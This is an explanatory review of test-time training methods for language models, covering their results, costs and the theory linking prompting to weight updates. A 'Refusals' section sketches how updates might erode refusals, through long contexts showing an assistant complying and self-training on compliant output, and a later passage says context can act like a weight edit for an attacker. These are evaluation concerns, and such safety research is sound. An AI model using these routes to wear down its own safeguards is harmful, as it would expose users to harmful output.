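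The updates preserve exact details very poorly. In the simplest needle-in-a-haystack test, with 128K tokens, full attention found the hidden item 99% of the time and TTT-E2E found it 6% of the time. The attention window covers one sixteenth of such a text, or about 6%, and a similar model with the same window and no updates scored 7%. TTT-E2E therefore seems to have found the item only when it fell inside the window. The weights hold information that helps predict a book, such as its subject and style, but not an arbitrary string of digits. This is a serious weakness for a user who wants a model to find one clause in a long contract.

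Training can also be slow because it requires computing gradients of gradients. TTT-E2E took 3.4 times as long to train as full attention on 8K contexts, although it was 1.2 times faster at 128K. Developers do most of their training on short texts, so the slowdown would affect most of it. The researchers propose starting from an ordinary pretrained transformer to limit the slowdown, but they had not yet tried this.

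### Training on the model's own output

TTT-E2E keeps updating its weights as it generates text. Once the model has generated enough tokens to fill a batch, it takes a gradient step on them and generates the next batch with the new weights. An answer of 8K tokens therefore includes up to eight rounds of training on the model's own output. Krause and colleagues had described the same option for dynamic evaluation, and expected it to make patterns in the generated text more likely to recur.

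Tandon and colleagues tested this by giving the 3-billion-parameter models 8K tokens from a book and having them generate another 8K. They then used a separate model, Qwen3-8B-Base, to score how predictable the combined text was, averaged over 512 samples. The text was more predictable with TTT-E2E than with full attention. The researchers also read about 20 samples and thought they were reasonable.

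This is limited evidence, as they acknowledge. Predictable text is not necessarily good, and repetitive text is very predictable. Both models also ran with a repetition penalty, which could have hidden a tendency for self-training to reinforce itself. The models had no instruction training, so the experiment can't show what happens when a chatbot trains on several pages of its own reasoning, including any mistakes in it.

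### In-Place TTT

TTT-E2E needs a model trained specifically for it, which is very expensive. Feng, Luo and colleagues at ByteDance and Peking University aimed to add test-time updates to existing models in *In-Place Test-Time Training* (April 2026).

Most current models use a gated MLP, which has three matrices instead of two. The first two turn a token's activations into a longer list of numbers, z. The third, called the down-projection, turns z back into a list of the usual length. In-Place TTT freezes the first two and uses the down-projection W as fast weights, with z as the key. After each chunk of text it makes the update

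W ← W + η Σ vₜzₜᵀ

where the sum runs over the tokens in the chunk. This is the additive write of linear attention, but W starts out full of pretrained knowledge instead of empty.

TTT layers take the value v from the current token. In-Place TTT computes it from a learned mixture of nearby token embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent tokens at the model's input), including those of upcoming tokens. If a report mentions "Inspector Okafor" once, the update associates the activations for "Inspector" with "Okafor", so the layer makes "Okafor" a more likely prediction when "Inspector" appears again. Feng and colleagues proved that, under simplifying assumptions, a next-token value raises the score of the correct continuation and leaves other scores almost unchanged, while a current-token value barely raises the correct continuation's score.

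In-Place TTT updates every sixth layer and resets the weights at the end of each document. It worked best with chunks of 512 to 1,024 tokens. The model still needs further training to use the updates. Qwen3-4B-Base was trained on about 35 billion more tokens, and a comparison model received the same training without the updates. On RULER, a benchmark of synthetic retrieval and tracking tasks in long texts, In-Place TTT raised the score from 74.3% to 78.7% at 64K tokens and from 74.8% to 77.0% at 128K, but lowered it from 96.6% to 96.1% at 4K. At 64K, Llama-3.1-8B gained 2.1 points and Qwen3-14B gained 2.7.

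It is unclear how much of the Qwen3-4B gain comes from the updates. To keep them from growing over long texts, Feng and colleagues capped the norm of each update (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) at 0.00001. That is tiny for a matrix with millions of entries, so training with the updates switched on may have helped more than the updates did at test time. Running the same trained model with updates switched off would settle this, but they report no such test.

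### TTT-NTP

In June 2026 Ouyang, Cai and Hu (2026), in *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction*, kept the down-projection as fast weights and changed what goes into it. Their method, TTT-NTP, takes the value from the model's own activations one position later:

vₜ = P hₜ₊₁

Here h is the input to the same MLP layer and P is a learned matrix. By the next position the model has read the next token and combined it with the earlier text, so hₜ₊₁ carries more context than a raw embedding. During further training, TTT-NTP writes chunk by chunk as In-Place TTT does. When it answers a question, it reads the whole prompt first and then makes a single change, ΔW, to each of the six or seven layers involved. ΔW minimises

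‖Y − (W + ΔW)X‖² + λ‖ΔW‖²

where the columns of X are the keys and those of Y the values, from at most the last 8,192 tokens of the prompt. The first term asks the layer to return the right value for every key, and the second keeps the change small. The problem has an exact solution:

ΔW = (Y − WX)Xᵀ(XXᵀ + λI)⁻¹

The model adds a scaled-down ΔW to W, writes its answer and restores the original weights. The change can't exceed 10% of the norm of W. The prompt's cached keys and values stay the same, so the change affects only the tokens of the answer.

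The last factor in the solution corrects for keys that are common or overlap, which would otherwise dominate the change. When Ouyang and colleagues left it out, Llama-3.1-8B's average on RULER fell to 12.6%, from 55.8% for the released model. This badly designed write changed only a handful of matrices, but it severely impaired the model until the reset.

The comparison used RULER, averaging over lengths from 4K to 32K. In-Place TTT and TTT-NTP had the same training data, computation, layers and chunk size, but differed in the value they stored and how they wrote it at test time.

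| Average RULER score (%) | Released model | Further training, no updates | In-Place TTT | TTT-NTP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.8 | 49.9 | 51.8 | 59.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 70.6 | 62.9 | 62.2 | 73.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 81.9 | 77.7 | 77.3 | 86.0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 68.6 | 68.9 | 66.9 | 71.4 |

TTT-NTP improved on all four released models by 2.9 to 4.1 points. In-Place TTT did worse than all four, so the second group found no gain from the first group's method under matched conditions.

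The two papers conflict less than this suggests. In three of the four models, most or all of the loss came from the further training, which caused a similar loss without any updates. Feng and colleagues compared their method with a model given the same further training, and they trained on 20 to 35 billion tokens, against at most 2 billion in the second paper. The test set-ups also differ a great deal. Llama-3.1-8B scored 93.9% at 4K after further training in the first paper, while the released version scored 65.1% in the second. In-Place TTT seems to be sensitive to how developers train it and to offer a small benefit at best on texts of ordinary length.

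Ouyang and colleagues also took gradient steps on the prompt with the released models, which had not been prepared for such updates. The change in average score ranged from −4.7 to +0.6 points, which is consistent with the flaw in dynamic evaluation described above.

On LongBench-v2, a set of questions about real documents, TTT-NTP raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 25.6% to 31.2% and Mistral-7B's from 26.5% to 30.2%. The test used 215 questions, so those gains amount to 12 and 8 more correct answers. Average scores on short tests of knowledge and common sense changed by about one point or less after the further training.

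### Selective and token-by-token updates

In-Place TTT writes every chunk of a text into the model's weights with equal strength, even if only one chunk matters to the user. *Select-TTT* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, October 2026) tested it on LongMemEval-S, which has 500 questions about chat histories of roughly 115,000 tokens. In-Place TTT raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct only from 33.4% to 33.6%. The researchers knew which chunks contained the answers, so they could vary the strength of those writes separately. Accuracy rose to 37.8% when they strengthened the writes for chunks with answers, and fell to 29.6% when they strengthened the writes for the rest.

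A deployed model doesn't know where the answer is, so Select-TTT estimates it. The method runs each chunk's activations through the model's own output layer and measures how much probability they give to the words of the user's question. It then multiplies the write for chunk i by a factor λᵢ:

W ← W + ηλᵢ Σ vₜzₜᵀ

The factors average about 1 and can't exceed 10, so relevant chunks get stronger writes and the others get weaker ones. Accuracy rose to 37.4% for the Llama model. For Qwen3-4B it was 28.8%, compared with 27.2% with no updates and 25.4% with uniform ones. The estimate of relevance is crude. With 2,048-token chunks, the top-ranked chunk contained the answer for only 20% of questions, although this was about twice the rate of the two standard measures Wu and colleagues tried.

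Select-TTT makes the weights depend on the question as well as the document. Two users who ask different questions about the same contract would get answers from different weights, and an operator can't prepare the weights before the question arrives.

*GradLev* (Liu and Liu, September 2026) instead updates the weights after every token. As with TTT layers, the obstacle is that training has to process the tokens one at a time. GradLev avoids this by predicting the updates. For a layer with input x, the update is −ηgxᵀ, where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. If every g for a text were known in advance, a computer could add up the updates for all positions in parallel. During training, a second network predicts each g, the main model computes the correct value, and the second network learns from the difference. The developer discards the second network before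 release, and the deployed model computes its own gradients.

Liu and Liu proved that this matches true token-by-token training when the guesses are perfect, but small errors in the guesses can grow. Their language model had 300 million parameters and updated only its last MLP. Its loss was 2.5707, compared with 2.5726 for updates every 256 tokens and 2.5733 for no updates. Average accuracy on eight tasks was 50.99%, 50.81% and 50.77%, respectively, and these differences are well within the margin of error. Liu and Liu call the work preliminary, and its main contribution is a faster way to train such models.

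### Refusals

None of the main experiments with TTT-E2E, In-Place TTT, TTT-NTP, Select-TTT or GradLev measured whether updates change a model's refusals. Most of the models could not have shown such a change, because they had not been trained to refuse requests. The clearest exception is Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model that Meta trained to decline harmful requests, but Wu and colleagues tested only how well it answered questions about conversations.

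The designs suggest what a test would need to include. TTT-E2E doesn't update its weights until it has a full batch, so short harmful requests would test only the starting weights. To test the updated weights, the same requests would have to follow thousands of tokens of other text. Some of that text should show an assistant complying with harmful requests, since the inner loss rewards the model for predicting whatever it reads. Long answers need testing too, because a model that has begun to comply will train on the compliant text it has written. With GradLev, even a short prompt changes the weights.

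Resets limit how long any damage could last. In-Place TTT and GradLev reset at the end of each document, and TTT-NTP resets after each answer, so a harmful prompt should not affect the next user if the operator follows the published procedure. However, a reset cannot correct an answer the model has already given. Ouyang and colleagues recommend broader evaluation, including tests of factuality and robustness, before anyone uses their method in consequential settings.

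## Fine-tuning on each request

A model can also adapt to a request through ordinary fine-tuning, without special layers. The operator's software gathers training data related to the request, takes some gradient steps from the released weights, answers with the changed weights and then restores the originals. Anyone who can fine-tune a model can do this. The main difficulty is finding something to train on, because a request doesn't come with a correct answer.

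### From photographs to retrieved text

The name "test-time training" comes from *Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2019), a paper on helping image classifiers handle blurred, noisy or otherwise unfamiliar photographs. A test photograph has no label, but software can rotate it by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees and train the network to predict the known angle. The network's shared early layers feed two branches, one for naming the object and one for predicting the angle, which the developer trains together. When a test photograph arrives, the software takes ten gradient steps on the angle task, using randomly cropped and flipped copies of that photograph. These steps change the shared layers, which also changes how the network names the object. The software discards the update after the network classifies the photograph.

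On video frames from seven classes of object, a plain classifier was right 41.4% of the time. Training on both tasks without test-time updates raised this to 42.4%, and adding the updates raised it to 45.2%. Accuracy on dogs rose from 14.7% to 21.6%, but the updates made no difference for aeroplanes, for which the angle task makes less sense. The method depends on the two tasks being related, so that reducing the error on one tends to reduce it on the other. Sun and colleagues also tried keeping each update for the next image, which a later section covers.

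*Test-Time Training on Nearest Neighbors for Large Language Models* (Hardt and Sun, 2023) applied the idea to text. The training data came from the Pile, a public collection of 210 million text sequences. For each test text, the system finds up to 50 of the most similar sequences, takes one gradient step on each, scores the model on the test text and resets the weights. Training worked better when the most similar sequence came first rather than last.

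Hardt and Sun measured bits per byte, which is proportional to the average prediction loss. Fine-tuning on 50 neighbours reduced it by about 20% across the whole Pile and by more than 60% on computer code, with most of the gain coming from the first 20 neighbours. The models were versions of GPT-2, which had seen little of the Pile's code, and GPT-Neo, which had trained on the entire Pile and gained less, so part of the benefit came from supplying material missing from the original training. Placing the neighbours in the prompt instead helped little overall, but these old models had short context windows and no training in using retrieved text, so the comparison is weak evidence about current ones.

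A replication by Zhou, Lindqvist and Li (2025) in *Reproducibility Report* confirmed the main pattern. With 20 neighbours, the smallest GPT-2's bits per byte on code fell to 51% of the original figure.

### Training on a puzzle's own examples

Some requests contain their own training data. In ARC, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, each puzzle shows two to seven pairs of coloured grids. The same unstated rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second, and the solver must apply it to a new grid. Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*, turned each puzzle into a small training set:

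1. Leave out one pair and treat it as the question, with the remaining pairs as examples. A puzzle with four pairs gives four practice puzzles with known answers.
2. Shuffle the order of the examples to make more practice puzzles.
3. Rotate, flip or recolour every grid in a practice puzzle in the same way, which leaves the logic of the puzzle intact. The total is capped at 250.

The software then trains a new LoRA adapter of rank 128 for that puzzle, going through the practice set twice. The adapted model solves several rotated and flipped versions of the real puzzle. The software reverses the transformations on its answers, takes a vote, and submits the top two, since ARC allows two attempts.

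Training on each puzzle raised the score of a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters from 18.3% to 47.1% on ARC's 400 public validation puzzles. Akyürek and colleagues had already fine-tuned the model on many synthetic puzzles, so per-puzzle training was only part of the preparation. The score was 53.0% with another group's fine-tuned model, and rose to 61.9% when they added a system that writes programs to solve the puzzles. This was close to the human average of 60.2%, but the combined system scored only 47.5% on a partly hidden set of puzzles.

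In tests on 80 puzzles, leaving rotations and other transformations out of the training data cut the number of solved puzzles by 55%. Training on single pairs instead of practice puzzles cut it by 38%, and sharing one adapter among all the puzzles cut it by 24%.

The method also worked on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 27 mostly verbal reasoning tasks. With ten examples per task, the model scored 50.5% when the examples were only in the prompt and 57.8% after training on them. But accuracy at evaluating logical expressions fell from 85.7% to 80.4%.

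The ARC scores are now mainly of historical interest. Akyürek and colleagues themselves list a score of 82.8% for OpenAI's o3, a general reasoning model. A harder successor, ARC-AGI-2, appeared in 2025, and *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that o3 scored 4% on it. Models have improved so much since then that this score does not indicate what current ones can do.

### One gradient step in theory

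Gozeten, Ildiz and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Training Provably Improves Transformers as In-context Learners*, studied a case simple enough to analyse mathematically, a single layer of linear attention that takes one gradient step. Each example pairs a list of d numbers, x, with a label y = β · x, where β is a hidden rule that the model has to work out. The prompt contains n labelled examples, which the layer combines into one vector:

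u = Σ yᵢxᵢ

For a new x, the layer predicts xᵀWu, where W is a d × d matrix set in pretraining. Test-time training uses k further labelled examples. If eⱼ is the layer's error on example j, one gradient step on the squared errors gives

W ← W + 2η (Σ eⱼxⱼ) uᵀ

The change is the outer product of two vectors, so it is a rank-one matrix, and 2d numbers determine all d² of its entries. The delta rule for fast weights also makes a rank-one change. Here the rank is one because all k training examples share the same prompt and therefore the same u. Akyürek and colleagues' practice puzzles each leave out a different pair, so in this model they would give several different vectors u and an update of higher rank.

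Gozeten and colleagues also worked out how much the step helps. If the labels contain no noise, the pretraining rules had no preferred direction and the step size is ideal, the expected error falls by approximately

k/(k + d) × (d/(n + d))³ × ‖β‖²

from a starting value of about ‖β‖² × d/(n + d). Suppose that ‖β‖² is 1 and k equals d. With a short prompt, n = d/2, the step cuts the error from 0.67 to 0.52. With a long prompt, n = 4d, it cuts the error only from 0.200 to 0.196. The step is therefore most useful when the prompt has too few examples for the model to work out the rule. A separate result shows that it also helps more when pretraining suits the new rule badly.

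With enough training examples, the step works better when W starts as all zeros than when it starts from pretrained weights. For n = d/2, this happens once k exceeds about 0.9d. The step makes only a rank-one change, which can't correct everything in the pretrained matrix that doesn't fit the new rule. A GPT-2-style transformer showed the same pattern on similar synthetic data. This doesn't imply that a language model would work better without pretraining, since a language model depends on pretraining for far more than one linear rule.

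Gozeten and colleagues then tested TabPFN, a transformer that classifies rows of a table from labelled rows in its prompt. After test-time training, it did almost as well with 200 rows in the prompt as it had with 1,000 before training. But the training used 1,000 rows, so the method shortened the prompt without reducing the need for labelled data.

### Test-time reinforcement learning

Many requests, such as a mathematics question, come with neither examples nor an answer. Zuo and colleagues' method, test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), trains on the model's own answers:

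1. Sample N answers to the question from the current model.
2. Take the most common final answer as the label.
3. Give a reward of 1 to each sample that matches the label and 0 to the rest.
4. Update the weights to make rewarded samples more likely, and repeat.

Suppose the question is how many positive whole numbers divide 36 exactly. The correct answer is 9. A common mistake is to list the pairs 1 × 36, 2 × 18, 3 × 12, 4 × 9 and 6 × 6 and count the 6 twice, which gives 10. The table shows two possible sets of eight samples.

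| | Final answers | Label | Samples rewarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct majority | 9 five times, 10 twice, 8 once | 9 | The five correct ones |
| Wrong majority | 10 five times, 9 twice, 8 once | 10 | Five wrong ones |

Zuo and colleagues mostly used GRPO, an algorithm that scores each sample against the others for the same question. It subtracts the average reward, here 0.625, from each sample's reward and divides by the standard deviation, about 0.48. The five majority samples score about +0.77 and the other three about −1.29. The scores are the same in both rows because the calculation doesn't use the true answer. In the second row, the update makes the double-counting mistake more likely and the two correct solutions less likely. If all eight samples agree, every score is zero and the question has no effect.

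Sampling more answers helps only if the model already favours the correct one. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates two sources of error. The error from having few samples shrinks exponentially as samples are added, but the error from a model whose most likely answer is wrong doesn't shrink. On a question with two possible answers, if the model is right 60% of the time, the majority is wrong in about 27% of votes with nine samples and 5% with 65. If the model is right only 40% of the time, those figures are 73% and 95%.

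A popular wrong answer can then win a larger share of the vote in each round, as *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes. The paper proposes checking answers with outside tools before rewarding them. In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Wu, Tan and colleagues observe that correct solutions are often in the minority on complex reasoning tasks, where help would be most useful.

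Even so, the original gains were large. Zuo and colleagues sampled 64 answers per question for the vote and trained on 32 of them. The table gives average accuracy for single answers on three sets of competition mathematics problems and on GPQA, which contains graduate-level science questions.

| Accuracy before and after TTRL (%) | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
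| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.9 → 23.3 | 34.8 → 56.6 | 60.5 → 80.5 | 31.8 → 33.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking mode off | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |

The trained models could beat the majority vote of the model they started from, because the labels improve as the model does. This is limited on GPQA because a model that scores 29% on its four-option questions is doing little better than guessing, so its votes carry little information.

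These experiments did not adapt the model to one request at a time. Zuo and colleagues trained on all the questions in a benchmark, making 80 passes through AIME 2024 and ten through MATH-500, and kept the changes throughout. Accuracy also rose on benchmarks the model had not trained on. It is less clear what the models were learning. Wang and colleagues point to earlier work in which models improved even with spurious rewards, and to concerns that some models had memorised test questions.

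A result from September 2026 suggests that TTRL mostly brings out abilities that a model already has. In *Label-Free Steering*, Vakada, Li and Ji (2026) froze all the weights of Qwen2.5-7B and trained only one added bias vector in each of its 28 MLP layers. A bias vector is a list of numbers that a layer adds to its output regardless of the input. The vectors contain about 100,000 numbers, about 1/76,000 as many as full TTRL trains. Accuracy on MATH-500 reached 76.67%, compared with 80.5% for full TTRL in Zuo and colleagues' experiments. Using the true answers as labels gave 75.47%, so using majority labels did not lower accuracy here. On 4,500 other problems, the same vectors raised accuracy from 46.3% to 70.9%. So few numbers seem unlikely to store much new mathematics.

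Vakada and colleagues also found that, on MATH-500, a single sample gave the correct label 40.6% of the time, while a vote among 64 samples gave it 79.7% of the time. The same voting also affects safety behaviour. In *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Khattar, Rashid and colleagues (2026) found that TTRL reinforces whichever response to harmful prompts already dominates, whether refusing or complying, as a later section explains.

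### Training on one research problem

For some problems, a program can score any proposed solution even though nobody knows the best one. In *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) used such scores as rewards to train a model on a single research problem. Their method, TTT-Discover, makes 512 attempts in each of 50 rounds. Each attempt is a piece of code, and most start from a stored earlier solution. After each round, the software takes one gradient step on a rank-32 LoRA adapter.

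Ordinary reinforcement learning raises the average reward, but a researcher needs only one excellent solution. TTT-Discover therefore weights each attempt by e^(βR), where R is its reward and β controls how strongly the best attempts dominate, then divides by the average weight and subtracts 1. Suppose three attempts earn rewards of 1, 2 and 3. Subtracting the average reward would give them scores of −1, 0 and +1. With β = 2, TTT-Discover gives them −0.95, −0.65 and +1.60, so the update discourages the second attempt as well as the first and reinforces only the third. Similarly, the software favours stored solutions that have led to the best single result, with a bonus for those it has rarely tried.

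The model was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Yuksekgonul and colleagues reported every problem they attempted:

- **Mathematics:** On a problem about overlapping sets that Paul Erdős posed in 1955, they lowered the best known upper bound from 0.380924 to 0.380876. They also improved one of two bounds on autocorrelation inequalities, from 1.50314 to 1.50287, but fell short on the other. On circle packing they only matched the existing record.
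- **GPU programs:** For an operation used in protein-structure prediction, their code took 1,161 microseconds on an Nvidia H100 chip, compared with 1,371 for the best human entry in a competition. In a second competition, their code was not significantly better than the best human entry.
- **Other fields:** They scored 567,062 in a past programming contest whose best human entry had scored 566,997, and raised the score on a task of removing noise from single-cell biology data from 0.64 to 0.71.

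One comparison isolated the effect of training by giving the unchanged model the same 25,600 attempts. On the Erdős problem, the unchanged model reached 0.380906, which also beat the previous record, so sampling alone accounts for some of the trained model's success. On the GPU task, its best program took 5,390 microseconds, more than four times as long as the trained model's, so the weight updates made a large difference there.

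Later papers differ on whether the main model's weights need to change. *CURIO* (2026) keeps the reinforcement learning and adds a curiosity signal, which led to more varied code. Jiang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving in Thought Space*, train only a small model that suggests strategies and freeze the large model that writes the code. *Can Test-Time Memory Evolution Outperform Test-Time Training for Scientific Discovery?* (2026) changes no weights at all. Its system records lessons from earlier attempts and gives them to the model. It beat test-time training with each of three models on five mathematical tasks, and in one comparison used about 83% to 85% less computation. Five tasks are too few to settle the question, but they show that learning from experience on a problem doesn't always require new weights.

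Yuksekgonul and colleagues did the training on Tinker, a commercial fine-tuning service from Thinking Machines, for around $500 per run. A customer of such a service can retrain a model with about 120 billion parameters for one problem without owning the hardware.

### What per-request training costs

An ordinary request takes one pass through the prompt and then one pass for each token of the answer. As with dynamic evaluation, a gradient step takes roughly three times as much arithmetic as reading the same text, but the number of steps adds more to the total. Akyürek and colleagues train on up to 250 practice puzzles, twice each, which at the limit takes about 1,500 times the arithmetic of reading the original puzzle once.

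| Method | Work for one adaptation | Reported time or cost |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours (Zhou and colleagues), models of 1.3 to 1.5 billion parameters | Training on 20 retrieved texts | 93 to 130 seconds per test text on a mathematics dataset |
| ARC (Akyürek and colleagues), up to 8 billion parameters | Up to 250 practice puzzles, twice | About 7 minutes per puzzle on one A100 chip, including the answer |
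| TTRL (Zuo and colleagues) | 64 samples per question, over many passes | Eight A100 chips for a whole benchmark |
| TTT-Discover (Yuksekgonul and colleagues) | 25,600 attempts and 50 gradient steps | About $500 per problem |

The times come from different hardware and software, and engineering can reduce them considerably. *Product of Experts with LLMs* (2025), which describes another ARC system, reports 12 seconds of training per puzzle for its Llama model and 51 seconds for a larger one, on a single consumer graphics card. Vakada and colleagues' bias vectors needed 16 to 18.5 times fewer GPU-hours than full TTRL. Sun and colleagues estimated that they could skip the updates for about 80% of their test images with little loss of accuracy.

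Even 12 seconds is a long wait before a chatbot starts to reply. The method makes more sense when an answer is valuable and nobody needs it immediately, as in research. TTT-Discover costs $500 for 25,600 attempts, or about 2 cents each. That is expensive for a chat but cheap for a faster program that a company will run millions of times.

Fine-tuning on each request also makes it harder to serve many users. A provider normally processes many requests together because they all use the same weights. With adapters, the server does not need a full copy of the weights for each request, but it still has to store, load and apply a different adapter for each one. The keys and values it cached under the original weights also no longer match the adapted model. Resetting the model takes almost no work by comparison, because the server only has to delete the adapter.

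## Whether updates during inference count as training

All language models carry information forward from the text they read. A transformer keeps it in a cache, a fast-weight layer in a matrix, and per-request fine-tuning in an adapter. In each case, the stored numbers affect what the model outputs next. Some researchers therefore argue that running a model and training it differ mainly in how they are described. The mathematics behind this argument is mostly sound, but two updates with the same equation can still differ in which weights they change and how long the change lasts.

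### Attention as a kind of learning

Tandon and colleagues point out that ordinary attention is a special case of key-value binding. A TTT layer becomes attention when its memory has no weights and uses a kernel estimator, a statistical method that stores every example and predicts by averaging the stored values, giving more weight to those with similar keys. The cache is the list of stored examples. On this view, a transformer learns from its prompt by storing it, as a nearest-neighbour method does with its data.

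TTT-E2E takes gradient steps on a model's MLP layers, but Tandon and colleagues note that it can also be seen as a recurrent network, which updates a fixed-size state as it reads text. In their 760-million-parameter model, that state consists of 88 million MLP weights.

### In-context learning as gradient descent

In-context learning is a model's ability to learn a task from examples in its prompt without changing its weights. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson et al., 2022) proposed that transformers do this by performing gradient descent within their ordinary computation.

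Their basic case is linear regression. The prompt contains N examples, each pairing an input xᵢ with a target yᵢ, and the model must predict the target for a new input x. Suppose that a separate linear model starts with weights of zero and takes one gradient step on the average squared error, with learning rate η. Its weights and its prediction are then

W = (η/N) Σ yᵢxᵢᵀ
Wx = (η/N) Σ yᵢ(xᵢ · x)

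The second line is also linear attention, with the inputs as keys, the targets as values and the new input as the query. If the examples are (1, 0) with target 2 and (0, 1) with target 3, and η is 2, the gradient step gives the weights (2, 3) and predicts 5 for the input (1, 1). Linear attention adds 2 × 1 and 3 × 1 and also gets 5, without computing the weights (2, 3). von Oswald and colleagues proved that a linear attention layer with suitable weights can reproduce such a step from any starting weights.

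To check whether training finds this solution, they trained a single linear attention layer on random regression problems with ten examples each. Its loss matched that of one gradient step. Averaging the trained weights with the hand-built ones left the loss unchanged, which suggests that both implement the same algorithm. Deeper models did better than plain gradient descent by also correcting for the curvature of the loss. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) argues that such models use a second-order method, which takes curvature into account, rather than gradient descent.

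Even in this simple setting, reading a prompt differs from updating the weights. The linear attention layer that Gozeten and colleagues analysed predicts xᵀWu, where u combines the examples in the prompt and Wu is the layer's estimate of the hidden rule. A new prompt changes the estimate by changing u, whereas an explicit gradient step changes W, which determines how the layer turns any prompt into an estimate. If the operator doesn't reset W, the step also shifts the estimate for the next prompt, in proportion to the overlap between the two prompts' u vectors.

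### Objections from real language models

von Oswald and colleagues expected their findings to explain only a limited part of in-context learning. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, argue that the findings say little about models trained on ordinary text. Showing that some transformer can carry out gradient descent, after training on nothing but regression problems, doesn't show that a language model does so.

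The hand-built weights also differ greatly from real ones. At the size of LLaMA-7B, an early open model from Meta, more than 99.99% of the entries in the key and query matrices would have to be zero, while the real matrices are far denser. One of the hand-built matrices also contains the number of examples, and it is unclear how a model could have this number in advance.

Shen and colleagues also compared how in-context learning and gradient descent behave. Gradient descent on a whole batch gives the same result whatever the order of the examples, whereas in-context learning depends heavily on order. Many test-time methods train on one example at a time, so order affects them too, but LLaMA-7B's in-context answers were more sensitive to order than its answers after fine-tuning with two such methods. When the researchers fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on the same one to eight examples that they had put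 in the prompt, the likely next words from the fine-tuned and prompted models overlapped less than those from two prompts with the same examples in a different order. Fine-tuning also needed more data than prompting. Its accuracy on a news classification task rose from 42% with eight examples to 69% with 512.

These results are good evidence against a general equivalence between prompting and fine-tuning. They don't rule out something like gradient descent on a small part of the network, since Shen and colleagues could test only a few of the possible parts. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen and Chaudhry, 2025) later compared models given the same information in context or through fine-tuning, and found that models could generalise more flexibly from context. Moving information from the prompt into the weights can therefore change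 what a model does with it.

### The prompt as an implicit weight change

A different equivalence holds exactly, even for realistic networks. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, consider an attention layer followed by an MLP whose first matrix is W. Suppose that the attention layer's output for a token is a without the prompt and a + δ with it. The MLP then receives exactly the same signal if the prompt is removed and W changes by

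ΔW = (Wδ)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

because (W + ΔW)a = W(a + δ). This is a rank-one change, like a single write to a fast-weight memory. The computer never makes it. It is simply a change that would have had the same effect as the prompt. In a ten-layer transformer trained on regression, the two computations agreed to about one part in a million. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (2025) extends the proof to blocks like those in Google's Gemma models.

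Each token requires a different weight change. If W is the identity matrix and the prompt moves a token's activations a from (1, 0) to (1, 1), ΔW has the rows (0, 0) and (1, 0). The same ΔW has no effect on a token whose activations are (0, 1), even if the prompt would have changed them. As Dherin and colleagues acknowledge, this suggests that no single weight update can reproduce a prompt's effect exactly. They did find a fixed update that approximated the effect well, but only in a one-layer model trained on regression.

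Dherin and colleagues also rewrite the sequence of implicit changes as gradient descent, but caution that this is partly a matter of algebra. Any series of additions to a matrix can be written this way if each step's loss is chosen so that its gradient produces the required addition. The identity also holds for an untrained network with random weights. They report more informative evidence from a model trained on regression, where the implicit changes pointed in similar directions to those from actual fine-tuning. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) leaves the same analysis of models trained on language to future work.

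The exact result shows that a prompt can be as powerful as a weight edit. This matters for safety because an attacker who can write anything into the context doesn't necessarily need access to the weights. Unlike a real weight edit, which stays until somebody removes it, the implicit edit disappears with the prompt.

### Test-time training as linear attention

The work discussed so far describes ordinary inference as a form of training. *Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention* (Liu, Elflein and colleagues, 2026), presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, instead describes a form of test-time training as ordinary inference. It covers layers that train a memory by key-value binding.

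Suppose that the memory network ends in a plain matrix W, so that f(x) = Wφ(x), where φ stands for all its earlier layers. The gradient for W is always an outer product of the error signal at the output and the features φ(k) coming in. One gradient step followed by a query q therefore gives

W ← W + gφ(k)ᵀ, where g = −η ∂ℓ/∂f(k)
z = (W + gφ(k)ᵀ) φ′(q)

Here φ′ is the earlier layers after their own update. After a whole text, the output is

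z = (W₀ + Σ gᵢφᵢ(kᵢ)ᵀ) φ′(q)

Linear attention computes (Σ vᵢkᵢᵀ)q. By the theorem, the trained memory performs the same computation with transformed queries, keys and values, plus a starting matrix W₀. Adding momentum only rescales each gᵢ. Earlier work had established the equivalence for a single-matrix memory that starts at zero, and Liu and colleagues extended it to memories with several layers.

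They believe these layers do not really memorise pairs and look them up, and they tested this on LaCT, Zhang and colleagues' large-chunk design. Their 760-million-parameter language model had a perplexity of 16.43 on books.

- **More training steps:** Taking extra inner-loop steps at inference reduced the memory's own loss but made the model's predictions worse.
- **Gradient ascent:** They retrained the model from scratch with every inner update reversed, so that each step made the memory's loss worse. Perplexity was 16.19, slightly better than before.
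- **No separate queries:** Reading the memory with the current token's key instead of its query gave 16.18.

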